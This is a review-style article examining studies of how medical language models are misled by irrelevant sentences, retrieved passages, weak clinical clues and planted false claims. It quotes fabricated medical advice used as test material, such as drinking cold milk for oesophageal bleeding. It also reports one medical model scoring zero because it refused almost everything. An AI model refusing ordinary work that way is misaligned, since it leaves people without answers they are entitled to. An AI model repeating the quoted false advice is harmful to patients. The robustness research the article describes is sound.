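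These small models seem to have much of the information they need to filter, but they do not reliably use it when they choose an answer. This is a narrower failing than lacking a filtering mechanism, and it may explain why telling them to ignore irrelevant text helps so little. But the parrot is an easy case, because a remark about feathers has almost nothing in common with a blood disorder. An old, irrelevant diagnosis in the patient's own history would fit the surrounding text much better.

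Step-by-step reasoning reduces the loss somewhat. The open model Qwen3-8B lost 13.1 points on MedDistractQA with its reasoning mode off and 7.5 with it on. It also started from a higher score with reasoning on, so its net loss fell from about a fifth of its correct answers to about a tenth. Today's leading models reason at length before answering and are much stronger than those Vishwanath and colleagues tested. They would probably lose little accuracy from an obviously irrelevant sentence, such as a joke about a mystery novel, but none of these studies tested them.

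Vishwanath and colleagues did not give their questions to physicians, so the claim that physicians filter better also needs evidence. Physicians and models have been compared on a different kind of irrelevant change, the wording of a patient's message. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) kept the clinical facts the same but added typing errors, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic language, and swapped or removed references to the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, then recommended whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or receive something such as a laboratory test.

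The models' suggestions to manage at home increased by 7 to 9 percent across nine kinds of change, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. Slang and dramatic expressions had the largest effect. The models also made about 7 percent more errors for female patients, and were more likely to tell them to stay at home even after the researchers removed every gender cue. Errors toward home care are worse than a drop in accuracy would suggest, because wrongly keeping a sick patient at home is usually more dangerous than arranging an unnecessary visit.

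Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. This is the best support here for the idea that clinicians ignore things that models do not, but the changes were to tone and typing, and physicians may do less well with irrelevant facts. Wording can also carry clinical meaning, since a hesitant message may come from a patient with milder symptoms. According to *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares clinicians with models on changes of gender, style and format, some altered forms can hide or play down clinical information.

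### What a search of the medical literature returns

Retrieved passages are meant to help a model answer, but many are irrelevant. Vishwanath and colleagues also tested their models on MedQA questions with excerpts added from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. Most models did worse, with results ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. Passages that the search ranked as closer to the question were no more useful than the others.

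They suggest that the textbook passages distracted the models in the same way as the jokes. Models hurt more by one tended to be hurt more by the other, but the relationship was weak. The loss from jokes accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the loss from textbook passages. Finding out what goes wrong requires reading the passages.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical students, residents and fellows judge the relevance of passages retrieved for 200 questions, half from patients and half from exam preparation. They first divided the correct answers into 1,924 facts that an adequate reply must contain. A search of research abstracts, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia then supplied 16 passages per question to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The reviewers counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one required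 fact.

Only 21.8% of the passages passed, and none passed for 31% of the questions. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B included some of this in its reply.

The models were poor at choosing among the passages. Of the passages GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant, and it left about half of the relevant ones uncited. Of those Llama-3.1-8B cited, 43.0% were relevant, but it cited only 27.4% of the relevant passages. Picking at random would have given about 22% relevant citations, so both models did roughly twice as well as chance. This is further evidence that they do some filtering, but their accuracy is poor for a medical reference tool.

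With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's replies that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, a drop of 12 replies out of 200. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a drop of two replies. The experts agreed only moderately about what counted as an error, so these differences are uncertain. Some individual mistakes are clear. For example, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg but had not examined which dose was safest.

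Retrieval also made the models omit more required facts. Among the facts for which the search found no support, Llama-3.1-8B covered 46.7% without retrieval and 39.4% with it, while GPT-4o's coverage fell less, from 58.1% to 56.4%. Llama-3.1-8B had been able to supply some of these facts from its training, but omitted them when the passages did not mention them. Multiple-choice tests do not measure such omissions, and a clinician reading a fluent reply may not notice them.

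Kim and colleagues then measured accuracy on a larger scale, using five sets of exam questions and 1,278 published case challenges from the *JAMA* journals. They also tried two improvements to retrieval. The model first answered the question unaided, and the program searched with the reasoning from that answer instead of the original question. A filter trained on the experts' judgements then removed passages that seemed irrelevant.

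| Accuracy (%) | Exams: no retrieval | Exams: ordinary | Exams: improved | *JAMA*: no retrieval | *JAMA*: ordinary | *JAMA*: improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the score of GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the comparison, by five points on the *JAMA* cases. All nine models that Kim and colleagues tested on the exam questions did better with the improved version than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest still did slightly better with no passages at all.

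Searching with the model's own first answer can miss evidence for the correct diagnosis when that answer is wrong. In one child's case, the first answer favoured parvovirus B19, so the program searched for evidence about parvovirus and found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child actually had.

### One distracting sentence beside a good explanation

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieved text with text that a radiologist had written for the purpose, to tell whether errors came from the search returning the wrong passages or the model misusing the right ones. In the study, 34 open models answered the 200 multiple-choice radiology questions of the RadSaFE-200 benchmark under six conditions.

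For the "clean evidence" condition, the radiologist wrote a short explanation of why the correct answer was correct, typically about 32 words, without giving its letter. For the "conflict evidence" condition, he added one distracting, partly conflicting or less relevant sentence that did not make the correct answer wrong or the question ambiguous. He labelled an option high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The last column below gives high-risk errors as a share of all wrong answers, calculated from the first two columns.

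| What the model received | Correct answers | High-risk errors | High-risk share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone (closed-book) | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| Clean evidence and one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| As many retrieved passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

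The distracting sentence lowered scores by 1.6 points, compared with around 10 for open models in MedDistractQA. The sound explanation beside the sentence probably reduced its effect, as knowledge of the disease might. The distracting sentences also differed between the two studies, since the radiologist did not have to build his around a wrong option and some of his were merely less relevant.

This one sentence raised the overall rate of wrong answers from 5.9% to 7.5%, an increase of more than a quarter. Wind and colleagues emphasise that high-risk errors rose by about a third while accuracy barely moved, but that compares a relative change with an absolute one. For an average model, the sentence added about three errors in 200 questions, about two of them high-risk. The high-risk share of errors stayed between 40% and 47% in all six conditions (last column), so high-risk errors mostly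 rose and fell with errors in general. Whether an option is high-risk is also a matter of judgement, and a second radiologist agreed with the first only 60% of the time.

Multi-step search, in which a program looked up each answer option separately and compiled a report, gave more correct answers than a single search but also slightly more high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues also counted dangerous answers that a model gave consistently when asked the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times. These made up 5.7% of answers after a single search and 8.0% after a multi-step one, the same as with no evidence. In these cases, a clinician who repeated the question to check the tool would get the same wrong answer again. Perhaps an organised report favouring the wrong option misleads a model more than a few loose passages do, but the experiment did not test this.

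Filling the prompt with as much retrieved text as it could hold raised accuracy by only half a point over the closed-book condition and took 50% longer. About 32 words of clean evidence written by the radiologist raised it by more than 20 points. He knew the correct answer when he wrote the evidence, so no search engine could be expected to match that gain. The result still shows that these models can use good evidence when they have it, and that most of the shortfall with retrieval arose before the model began to answer.

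### Abstracts that contradict each other

Relevant passages may still be outdated or contradict each other. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied this using questions patients ask about medicines, such as what to know before taking one. They took the reference answers from leaflets published by Australia's medicines regulator and gathered research abstracts from 1975 to 2025. A separate program estimated how strongly each abstract contradicted the others found for the same question. Five open models then answered the questions using five abstracts at a time, either the best matches to the question, the most contradictory or the least contradictory.

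Javadi and colleagues report that ROUGE-1 scores fell by 18.2% on average when the models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of the best matches. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer, not whether the reply is correct, so a correct reply in different words scores badly and a wrong one in similar words can score well. The reported average also seems too high, because the scores printed for the five models fell by between 4% and 20%, or about 12% on average.

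Contradiction can explain only part of even that smaller fall. The models also scored lower with the least contradictory abstracts than with the best matches, and by the printed figures this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the total decline. Most of the loss therefore came from using abstracts that matched the question less well, and the remaining quarter from choosing contradictory abstracts over consistent ones.

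The study is even less informative about outdated evidence. Although the abstracts covered 50 years, the researchers did not compare replies based on old abstracts with those based on new ones. The formula for choosing the best matches also favored recent publications, so relevance and age changed together. The models were also small, and one had only 270 million parameters, which was tiny even in 2025. Conflicting abstracts could plausibly mislead models, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do. None of the experiments so far used a false statement supporting a wrong answer, which is a more direct way to mislead a model.

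### Why retrieval helps in one study and hurts in another

Retrieval raised average accuracy in RadSaFE-200, lowered it for most models in the textbook test, and did both in Kim and colleagues' study. These results are easier to reconcile if one counts two groups of questions separately. Retrieval can correct answers that the model would have got wrong, and it can spoil answers that the model would have got right. If *a* is the model's accuracy without retrieval, *g* the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils (the flip rate), then:

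change in accuracy = *g* × (1 − *a*) − *s* × *a*

Suppose retrieval corrects 12% of any model's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong. These rates are invented, but they reproduce Kim and colleagues' exam results fairly well. Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 53.9%, would gain 2.8 percentage points, and its measured gain was 2.1. Llama-3.1-70B, which started at 66.0%, would gain 0.8, and it gained 0.7. GPT-5.4, which started at 82.5%, would lose 2.0, and it lost 2.6. At these rates, retrieval would help only models that start below about 71%.

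Stronger models lost less accuracy to irrelevant sentences in MedDistractQA but more to retrieval in Kim and colleagues' study. The formula also shows how both results can hold. A strong model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil, so the same flip rate produces a larger net loss. The larger loss therefore need not mean that passages distract strong models more easily. Only the flip rates could show whether GPT-5.4 was more or less distractible than Llama-3.1-8B.

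The effect of retrieval depends as much on the questions as on the model. With the same search, Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.6 points on MedQA but gained 9.2 on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Llama-3.1-70B also lost on MedQA and gained on MedMCQA. Vishwanath and colleagues used only MedQA for their textbook test, and the losses they found agree with Kim and colleagues' results on the same questions. They might have reported that retrieval helps if they had used MedMCQA instead.

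For retrieval to help, the source has to contain information the model lacks. Wind and colleagues searched Radiopaedia, a specialist reference site, to answer radiology questions, which may be why retrieval helped even though their models already averaged 73.5% without it. The documents contained the answers to the guideline questions that Sivakumar and colleagues used, and adding three retrieved chunks doubled Llama-3.1-8B's score. A general textbook, by contrast, mostly repeats what a large model has already learned, so retrieving from it can correct few answers and can still turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

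Kim and colleagues therefore recommend testing any retrieval system against the same model without retrieval, and repeating the test whenever the model, search method, documents or intended use changes. They also note that their exam questions rarely involve the information for which hospitals most need retrieval, such as a recently revised guideline or a local protocol. A patient's chart is the clearest example, because no model can have learned this morning's potassium result in training. The chart has to be included even if the search also returns irrelevant text.

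## A vivid but weak clue: clinicians and models on the same cases

A recent trip to Nigeria makes malaria a more likely cause of a fever, and the reader has to judge how much more likely. A joke about a mystery novel is irrelevant to a child's infection, so the reader can ignore it. In July 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York compared how clinicians and language models handle details like the trip in the same written cases.

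Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, give the example of a 22-year-old man with five days of fever, cough and aching muscles. The reader must choose the most probable diagnosis from four options. The researchers count an upper respiratory tract infection as correct, and malaria is one of the wrong options. A second version of the case adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago. The options stay the same, so any change in the answers must be due to the trip.

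The team wrote 100 cases like this about common complaints such as chest pain, headache and rashes. The added detail concerned things such as travel, an exposure, a job or a relative's illness. Physicians on the team checked the cases against prevalence data and guidelines. They revised or removed any case in which the detail might make the suggested disease the most probable one, so that only weak clues would remain.

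Twenty-two models answered all 100 cases. Forty-seven clinicians each answered 24 questions drawn from 21 of the cases, and half of each clinician's questions included a clue. Twenty of the clinicians were senior physicians, 17 were doctors in specialist training, eight were medical students and two had other clinical roles. The table gives both groups' results for those 21 cases, with uptake as a share of all answers. The three strongest models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

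| | Uptake without clue | Uptake with clue | Correct without clue | Correct with clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The clue lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 32 points and the models' accuracy by 78.5 points. The clinicians' drop was somewhat larger than the 25-point drop that an early distracting feature caused among residents in Mamede's complex cases. The three strongest models diagnosed almost every case correctly without the clue, but at least 61% of those correct answers became wrong when the researchers added it. Random variation between runs cannot explain much of this, since the models hardly ever chose the suggested disease without the clue.

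All 22 models chose the suggested disease more often than the clinicians did as a group, with rates from 53.6% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. Stronger models generally lost less accuracy in the exam tests with irrelevant sentences, but the pattern was inconsistent here. GPT-5.4 chose the suggested disease 92.5% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B.

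The clinicians' errors were also more varied. With the clue, they gave 179 fewer correct answers out of 564. They chose the suggested disease 146 more times and the other two wrong options 33 more times, so the clue seems to have confused some clinicians without persuading them. With the clue, the models chose the other wrong options less often, and nearly all their errors were the suggested disease.

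The 27.8% figure is an average over very different groups. Twelve family physicians chose the suggested disease only 4.9% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the 26 American participants and 13.2% for the 17 Israelis. Family physicians see ordinary coughs and headaches all day, so we would expect their low rate if knowledge protects against distraction. But Nadkarni and Omar warn that these groups are small and that differences in recruitment may explain the contrasts. Excluding the medical students lowers the average only to 25.0%. The clinician data are interim, so these figures may change.

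The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes to test all 22 under the same settings. This probably understates how well the strongest models would do in a hospital tool that lets them reason before answering. Reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy loss on MedDistractQA, although the distractors there are irrelevant sentences, which are easier to dismiss than a travel history. The clinicians did not deliberate for long either. When the case included a clue, their median response time was 9 seconds for correct answers and 12 seconds for answers naming the suggested disease.

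### The 79 cases that clinicians did not see

The clue had a much smaller effect on the models across all 100 cases. Nadkarni and Omar report results for 20 models on the full set and on the 21 shared cases, so subtraction gives approximate figures for the other 79.

| Panel of 20 models | Uptake without clue | Uptake with clue | Correct without clue | Correct with clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 cases shared with clinicians | 1.6% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 8.4% |
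| Other 79 cases (calculated) | 29% | 50% | 54% | 43% |
| All 100 cases | 23.1% | 57.9% | 61.2% | 35.4% |

On the shared cases, the clue raised uptake by 87 points and lowered the panel's accuracy by 81 points. On the others, it raised uptake by about 21 points and lowered the panel's accuracy by about 11. The three strongest models did much better than the panel on the shared cases, but by the same subtraction, they were almost level with it on the other 79, where the models' uptake rose from about 29% to 48%.

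The comparison with clinicians is still fair for the 21 cases, because both groups answered them, and the models had higher uptake in every one. But the gap cannot be this large for weak clues in general. On the shared cases, the clue raised the panel's uptake by 61 points more than the clinicians'. Over all 100 cases, it raised the panel's uptake by only 35 points. If clinicians had ignored every clue in the other 79 cases, the gap over all 100 would have been about 29 points, and smaller if some of those clues had misled them.

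Nadkarni and Omar put the extra effect of the clue at 57.6 points for all the models together, with a 95% interval from 50.2 to 65.2. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the clinicians and models, so it accounts for how the result might vary with different people or models, but not with different cases.

The supplementary methods give no rule for choosing the 21 cases. The team may have picked the clearest ones for a short questionnaire, which would be sensible and would produce this pattern without any intention of flattering the clinicians. If almost nobody picks the suggested disease without the clue, uptake can rise a lot when the clue is added.

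The other 79 cases have a different weakness. Without any clue, the three strongest models agreed with the answer key on about 56% of them, compared with 99% of the shared cases. That is a poor score on four-option questions about common complaints. Some of these cases may be difficult, but in others the official answer may be open to dispute. Nadkarni and Omar point out that independent clinicians chose the intended diagnosis 86.3% of the time, which supports the answer key, but those clinicians saw only the 21 shared cases. The answers are therefore better supported for the shared cases, where the effect was unusually large, than for the other 79, where it was milder.

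### Three instructions to the models

The researchers also tested each model on the full set of cases under each of three instructions. The neutral one asked only for the most probable diagnosis. The base-rate instruction told the model to prioritize common causes and the whole presentation, and to treat vivid details as "non-decisive unless they materially change the probability". (A base rate is how common a disease is among patients of this kind.) The third told the model to act as a risk-averse clinician and give substantial weight to clues that made a rare, serious disease plausible.

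| Instruction | Three strongest: uptake without clue | Three strongest: uptake with clue | Three strongest: correct with clue | Panel of 20: uptake with clue | Panel of 20: correct with clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22.6% | 50.7% | 44.7% | 57.9% | 35.4% |
| Base rates | 15.9% | 25.6% | 68.5% | 35.1% | 57.1% |
| Rare and serious diseases | 42.2% | 73.5% | 23.5% | 75.1% | 18.9% |

The base-rate instruction halved the strongest models' uptake. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most, with its uptake falling from 50.8% to 20.0%. With this instruction, it was right about 75% of the time whether or not the case included a clue.

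This is a much better result than Vishwanath and colleagues got by telling models to ignore irrelevant information. One reason may be that the base-rate instruction was more specific. It named travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation, which are largely the kinds of detail the researchers had added, so it nearly identified the misleading details for the models.

The instruction also raised the strongest models' accuracy on cases without a clue, from 65.2% to 72.8%, probably because the answer key follows base rates and the instruction told the models so. But this explains only part of the instruction's overall benefit. The increase in uptake caused by the clue also shrank, from 28 points to 10, so the models did give the clue less weight.

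### Most probable or most dangerous

A doctor should consider malaria when a patient has a fever and has just returned from Nigeria. The country had 24% of the world's malaria cases in 2024, according to TravelHealthPro, a British travel-health service. In *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler*, a chapter of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's handbook, Huits, Hamer and Libman (2026) advise ruling out malaria in every patient who develops a fever after returning from an area where it is endemic. They call infection with *Plasmodium falciparum*, the most dangerous malaria parasite, a medical emergency. The clinicians and models that chose malaria may therefore have been cautious rather than distracted.

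The clinicians' reasons do not support this. Whenever a participant chose the suggested disease, the form recorded why. Of the 157 such answers to cases with a clue, 96 fell under anchoring on a case detail, 52 under judging the disease most probable, and only two under ruling out a serious diagnosis.

For the models, the evidence is less direct. The researchers searched samples of 500 explanations for several kinds of words, including the language of risk. With the clue present, 2.6% of explanations used such language under the neutral instruction, and 31.4% did under the instruction to watch for rare and serious diseases. Under the neutral instruction, then, models mostly chose the suggested disease without mentioning risk. Telling them to be careful also raised the strongest models' uptake from 51% to 74%, so they had not already been as cautious as they could be.

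This makes caution an unlikely explanation for most of the models' errors but does not rule it out. A model's explanation may not reveal what produced its answer, and the word search was crude. It found a mention of the clue in about 6% of the explanations for cases that had no clue.

Other research does not show that models consistently err towards caution. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used intensive-care records and found that models reacted more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to equally strong signs that it was improving, which would fit a tendency towards caution. But in a benchmark cited by Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were.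 Jia, Omar and colleagues found the opposite tendency in OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians.

Malaria may actually have been the most probable diagnosis. Nadkarni and Omar describe it as "far less probable than a common viral illness", but whether that is right depends on where the doctor works. In *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011*, Mendelson, Han and colleagues (2014) analysed records from specialist travel clinics around the world. Malaria accounted for 69% of feverish illnesses in travellers back from West Africa. The share is probably lower among patients seen elsewhere, because these clinics tend to see people whose doctors already suspect a tropical disease, and travellers with an ordinary cold seldom go to one.

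An emergency department is closer to the setting of the written case. Desmet, Henckaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Imported diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department*, reviewed 253 patients whom doctors in Leuven, Belgium, had tested for malaria after travel. Of the 173 who had come from sub-Saharan Africa, 38 (22%) had malaria. *Malaria relevance and diagnosis in febrile Burkina Faso travellers* reports almost the same share, 22.6%, among 306 feverish adults from malaria-free countries who were living or travelling in Burkina Faso.

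The man in the example also has a cough. In Leuven, respiratory symptoms had a likelihood ratio of 0.34 for malaria, so they cut the odds to about a third. The odds for a patient back from sub-Saharan Africa were 38 to 135, or 0.28. Multiplying by 0.34 gives odds of about 0.096, a probability of roughly 9%. Given the margin of error on the likelihood ratio, the probability could be anywhere from 4% to 18%.

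That estimate may be too low for Nigeria, because malaria is more common among travellers from West Africa than among those from eastern or southern Africa, but too high for the average coughing traveller, because the Leuven doctors chose whom to test. Nadkarni and Omar's description of the example also doesn't mention whether the man took tablets to prevent malaria, which a doctor would ask at once. All 40 malaria patients in Leuven had either taken no preventive tablets or stopped them too early. Still, a respiratory infection is a defensible answer for an emergency department, where the trip looks like a weak clue, though it might be a strong one in a specialist clinic.

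Nadkarni and Omar argue that prevalence does not affect their comparison, because the two cases in each pair differ only in the clue. This is true of the rise in uptake, which shows that the clue changed the answers. But whether the new answers were errors depends on prevalence, as does every accuracy figure in the study.

A doctor has to test for malaria even when its probability is only 9%. If missing a case were a thousand times as bad as doing an unnecessary blood test (an invented figure), testing would be worthwhile at any probability above one in a thousand. In *Fever in the Returning Traveler*, Van Dessel, Vanbrabant and colleagues (2026) advise emergency doctors that a patient back from a malarial area needs a prompt blood test, even though common infections remain more likely than tropical ones after a trip. They list a dry cough among the symptoms of malaria, so although the cough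 makes the disease less likely, it doesn't exclude it.

A good answer to the Nigerian case would therefore be something like "probably a viral infection, but test for malaria today", which the multiple-choice format doesn't allow. A model that chooses the respiratory infection gets full marks even if it would never have mentioned malaria. If it chooses malaria, it gets no marks, even if it would have listed a viral infection second and ordered the right test. We can't assume that a model that chooses correctly would also give the other possible diagnoses and the right test. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that the 21 models its researchers tested usually reached the correct final diagnosis but often failed to produce a sound list of possible diagnoses.

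### What the base-rate instruction could cost

In the Mount Sinai cases, choosing the disease the clue suggests is always wrong, because the researchers removed the cases in which that choice might have been right. A model could dismiss every travel history without reading further, and this would never lower its score. The study can therefore measure how many false alarms the base-rate instruction prevents, but not how many real cases of the rare disease it would cause a model to miss.

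Doctors do miss such cases. After five days of shivering and weakness, one Leuven patient saw a general practitioner, who prescribed paracetamol without testing for malaria. On the ninth day, the patient arrived at the emergency department with fever and impaired consciousness and needed intensive care for severe falciparum malaria. Five of the 40 malaria patients had seen a clinician before anyone considered the disease.

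Models can make the same kind of mistake without any instruction about base rates. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is close to a mirror image of the Mount Sinai test, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is typical of one disease. To make the second, a model replaced the findings that distinguish that disease from a close competitor, so the competitor becomes the correct diagnosis while most of the text stays the same. Chen and colleagues count how often a tested model that gets the first case right gives the same diagnosis for the second. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1% of them.

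Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and agents and report that leading models did well on the typical cases but often kept the original diagnosis when the decisive findings had changed. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the key symptoms altogether. These models gave the decisive details too little weight, whereas the Mount Sinai models gave too much to a single detail. A model can make both errors if it does not reliably judge how far a finding should shift the probabilities. An instruction to distrust vivid details would correct the overweighting but could make the underweighting worse.

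The risk is probably greatest with rare diseases. *MoBayes* (2026) compares a language model working alone with a system that leaves calculating probabilities to a separate program. The model alone did sharply worse on the rarest third of 49 diseases. The paper attributes this to the model's training text, in which common diseases appear more often. If a model already favours common diseases, instructing it to favour them more may be unnecessary.

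As a rough calculation, suppose that 9% of 1,000 coughing, feverish travellers, or 90, have malaria. Suppose also that the base-rate instruction makes a model name malaria 25 percentage points less often, about the fall in the strongest models' uptake, and that the fall is the same in patients who have the disease. (The last assumption is invented, since the study has no such patients.) The model would then raise about 230 fewer false alarms and miss about 23 more cases of malaria. It would give many more correct answers, but if the doctor relied on its diagnosis when deciding whom to test, the trade would be a bad one, because ten unnecessary blood tests do much less harm than one untreated case of falciparum malaria.

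The true fall among patients with malaria could be much smaller, because the instruction allows for details that "materially change the probability", and a good model might recognise them. Researchers could get a first estimate by testing models on the MedEinst pairs with both the neutral and base-rate instructions, and counting how many more of the changed diagnoses they miss with the base-rate instruction.

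## False statements placed in discharge notes and medical questions

The man with the fever really had been to Nigeria, so a model that chose malaria had at worst given too much weight to a true detail. Other experiments add false statements. In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues, from the same group at Mount Sinai, published a very large one in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Two physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes from the MIMIC database. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*. Several models treated this as ordinary guidance. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, pointed out in HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* that a patient who drank milk instead of going to an emergency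 room could die.

The team also used 140 health myths from social media and 300 short invented cases. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that 20 models answered more than 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's announcement gives lower figures of nine models and over a million prompts. With neutral wording, the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of prompts based on discharge notes and 8.9% of those based on social media. The rate across all three sources was 31.7% (50,108 of 158,000 prompts), but that average depends on how many prompts came from each source.

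In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, the neutral prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated content. The 46.1% therefore counts errors that models missed when instructed to find them. A hospital tool that summarises a note usually has no such instruction.

Eyal Klang, another senior author, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between discharge notes and social media only weakly supports this, because the claims themselves were different. The social media myths included one about rectal garlic, which many websites have presumably debunked. The discharge notes included advice to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. Hardly anyone has refuted that advice, and it was one sentence in a long document.

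Prompts that presented the same claim in different ways show more clearly that wording affects acceptance. Acceptance fell by 19.8 percentage points, to 11.9%, when the prompt added that many people supported the claim, and rose when it added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. These results don't show how much of the 37-point gap between the two sources is due to wording.

The averages are also a poor guide to current tools. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false statements, and Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. One medical model, MediPhi, scored 0% because it refused to answer almost everything. A model that flagged every sentence as false would also score 0%, so an acceptance rate should be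 reported with how often the model rejects good advice.

In an earlier study by the group, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short cases, each with an invented test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The six models tested elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, often confidently explaining what it meant. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

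GPT-4o did much worse in the 2025 study, where it was not told to look for errors, than in the later study, where it was. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the false content differed, but they suggest that a model can often recognise a false statement and still use it when its task is something else.

### Five kinds of false statement in exam questions

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a false statement changes a model's answer to a medical question, which matters more to a clinician than whether the model can spot the statement. The multiple-choice questions came from five existing collections, covering licensing exams, specialist problems and the stages of a patient's care. For each question, another model wrote one true sentence for the correct option and one false sentence in favour of each wrong option. The set has 10,932 questions.

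In the main test, the model received the question with a single false sentence. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations (some were the same model at two reasoning settings) fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the initially correct answers, 51.5% became wrong (the flip rate), and 45.4% changed to the option that the false sentence supported (uptake). That option therefore accounted for nearly nine in ten of the new errors.

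The false sentences were of five kinds. The examples below are shortened.

| Kind of false content | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| An invented exception or contraindication | A mother's recent vaccination exempts the family from preventive antibiotics | 64.1% |
| A wrong threshold or reference value | A heart-attack patient should get metoprolol whenever systolic pressure is above 90 | 60.9% |
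| A reversed relationship or sequence | Larger samples lower the threshold for statistical significance | 53.4% |
| A real finding read as a sign of the wrong disease | Fever, flank pain and blood in the urine mean a kidney infection | 50.4% |
| A striking but irrelevant detail | A recent blister on the eyelid means herpes of the cornea | 20.9% |

The last kind is the closest to the weak clues and irrelevant sentences of the earlier experiments. It did by far the least damage, and invented rules did the most. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because Zhou and colleagues matched each kind to questions where it fitted. For example, only a treatment question can have an invented contraindication, and models may already have lower confidence in their answers to treatment questions.

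The researchers randomly attributed the false claim to the patient, to an authority such as a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol, or to nobody, so comparing these sources is cleaner. The average flip rate was 18.5% for claims attributed to patients, 65.2% for unattributed claims and 69.5% for claims attributed to an authority.

Attributing a false claim to an authority made little difference on average, but the effect varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at high reasoning, changed 84.6% of its correct answers after an unattributed claim and 94.1% after one attributed to an authority. At medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 (55.1% unattributed, 47.1% attributed) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58.2% unattributed, 49.6% attributed) changed fewer answers when the claim was attributed to an authority.

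Attributing the claim to the patient made a much larger difference, which could matter for charts. "The patient believes he had a clot" presents the clot as a belief. If a clinician or an AI scribe shortens this to "history of clot", the note no longer shows that the claim came from the patient. The exam results suggest that a model would then be far more likely to rely on it.

### Differences between models and the effect of reasoning

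The table lists all 11 configurations. In the mixed test, the model received every sentence written for the question, including the true one supporting the correct option.

| Model and reasoning setting | Correct before | Correct after one false statement | Flip rate, one false statement | Flip rate, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9% | 47.8% | 39.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 4.2% |
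| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 70.3% | 43.2% | 42.6% | 9.4% |
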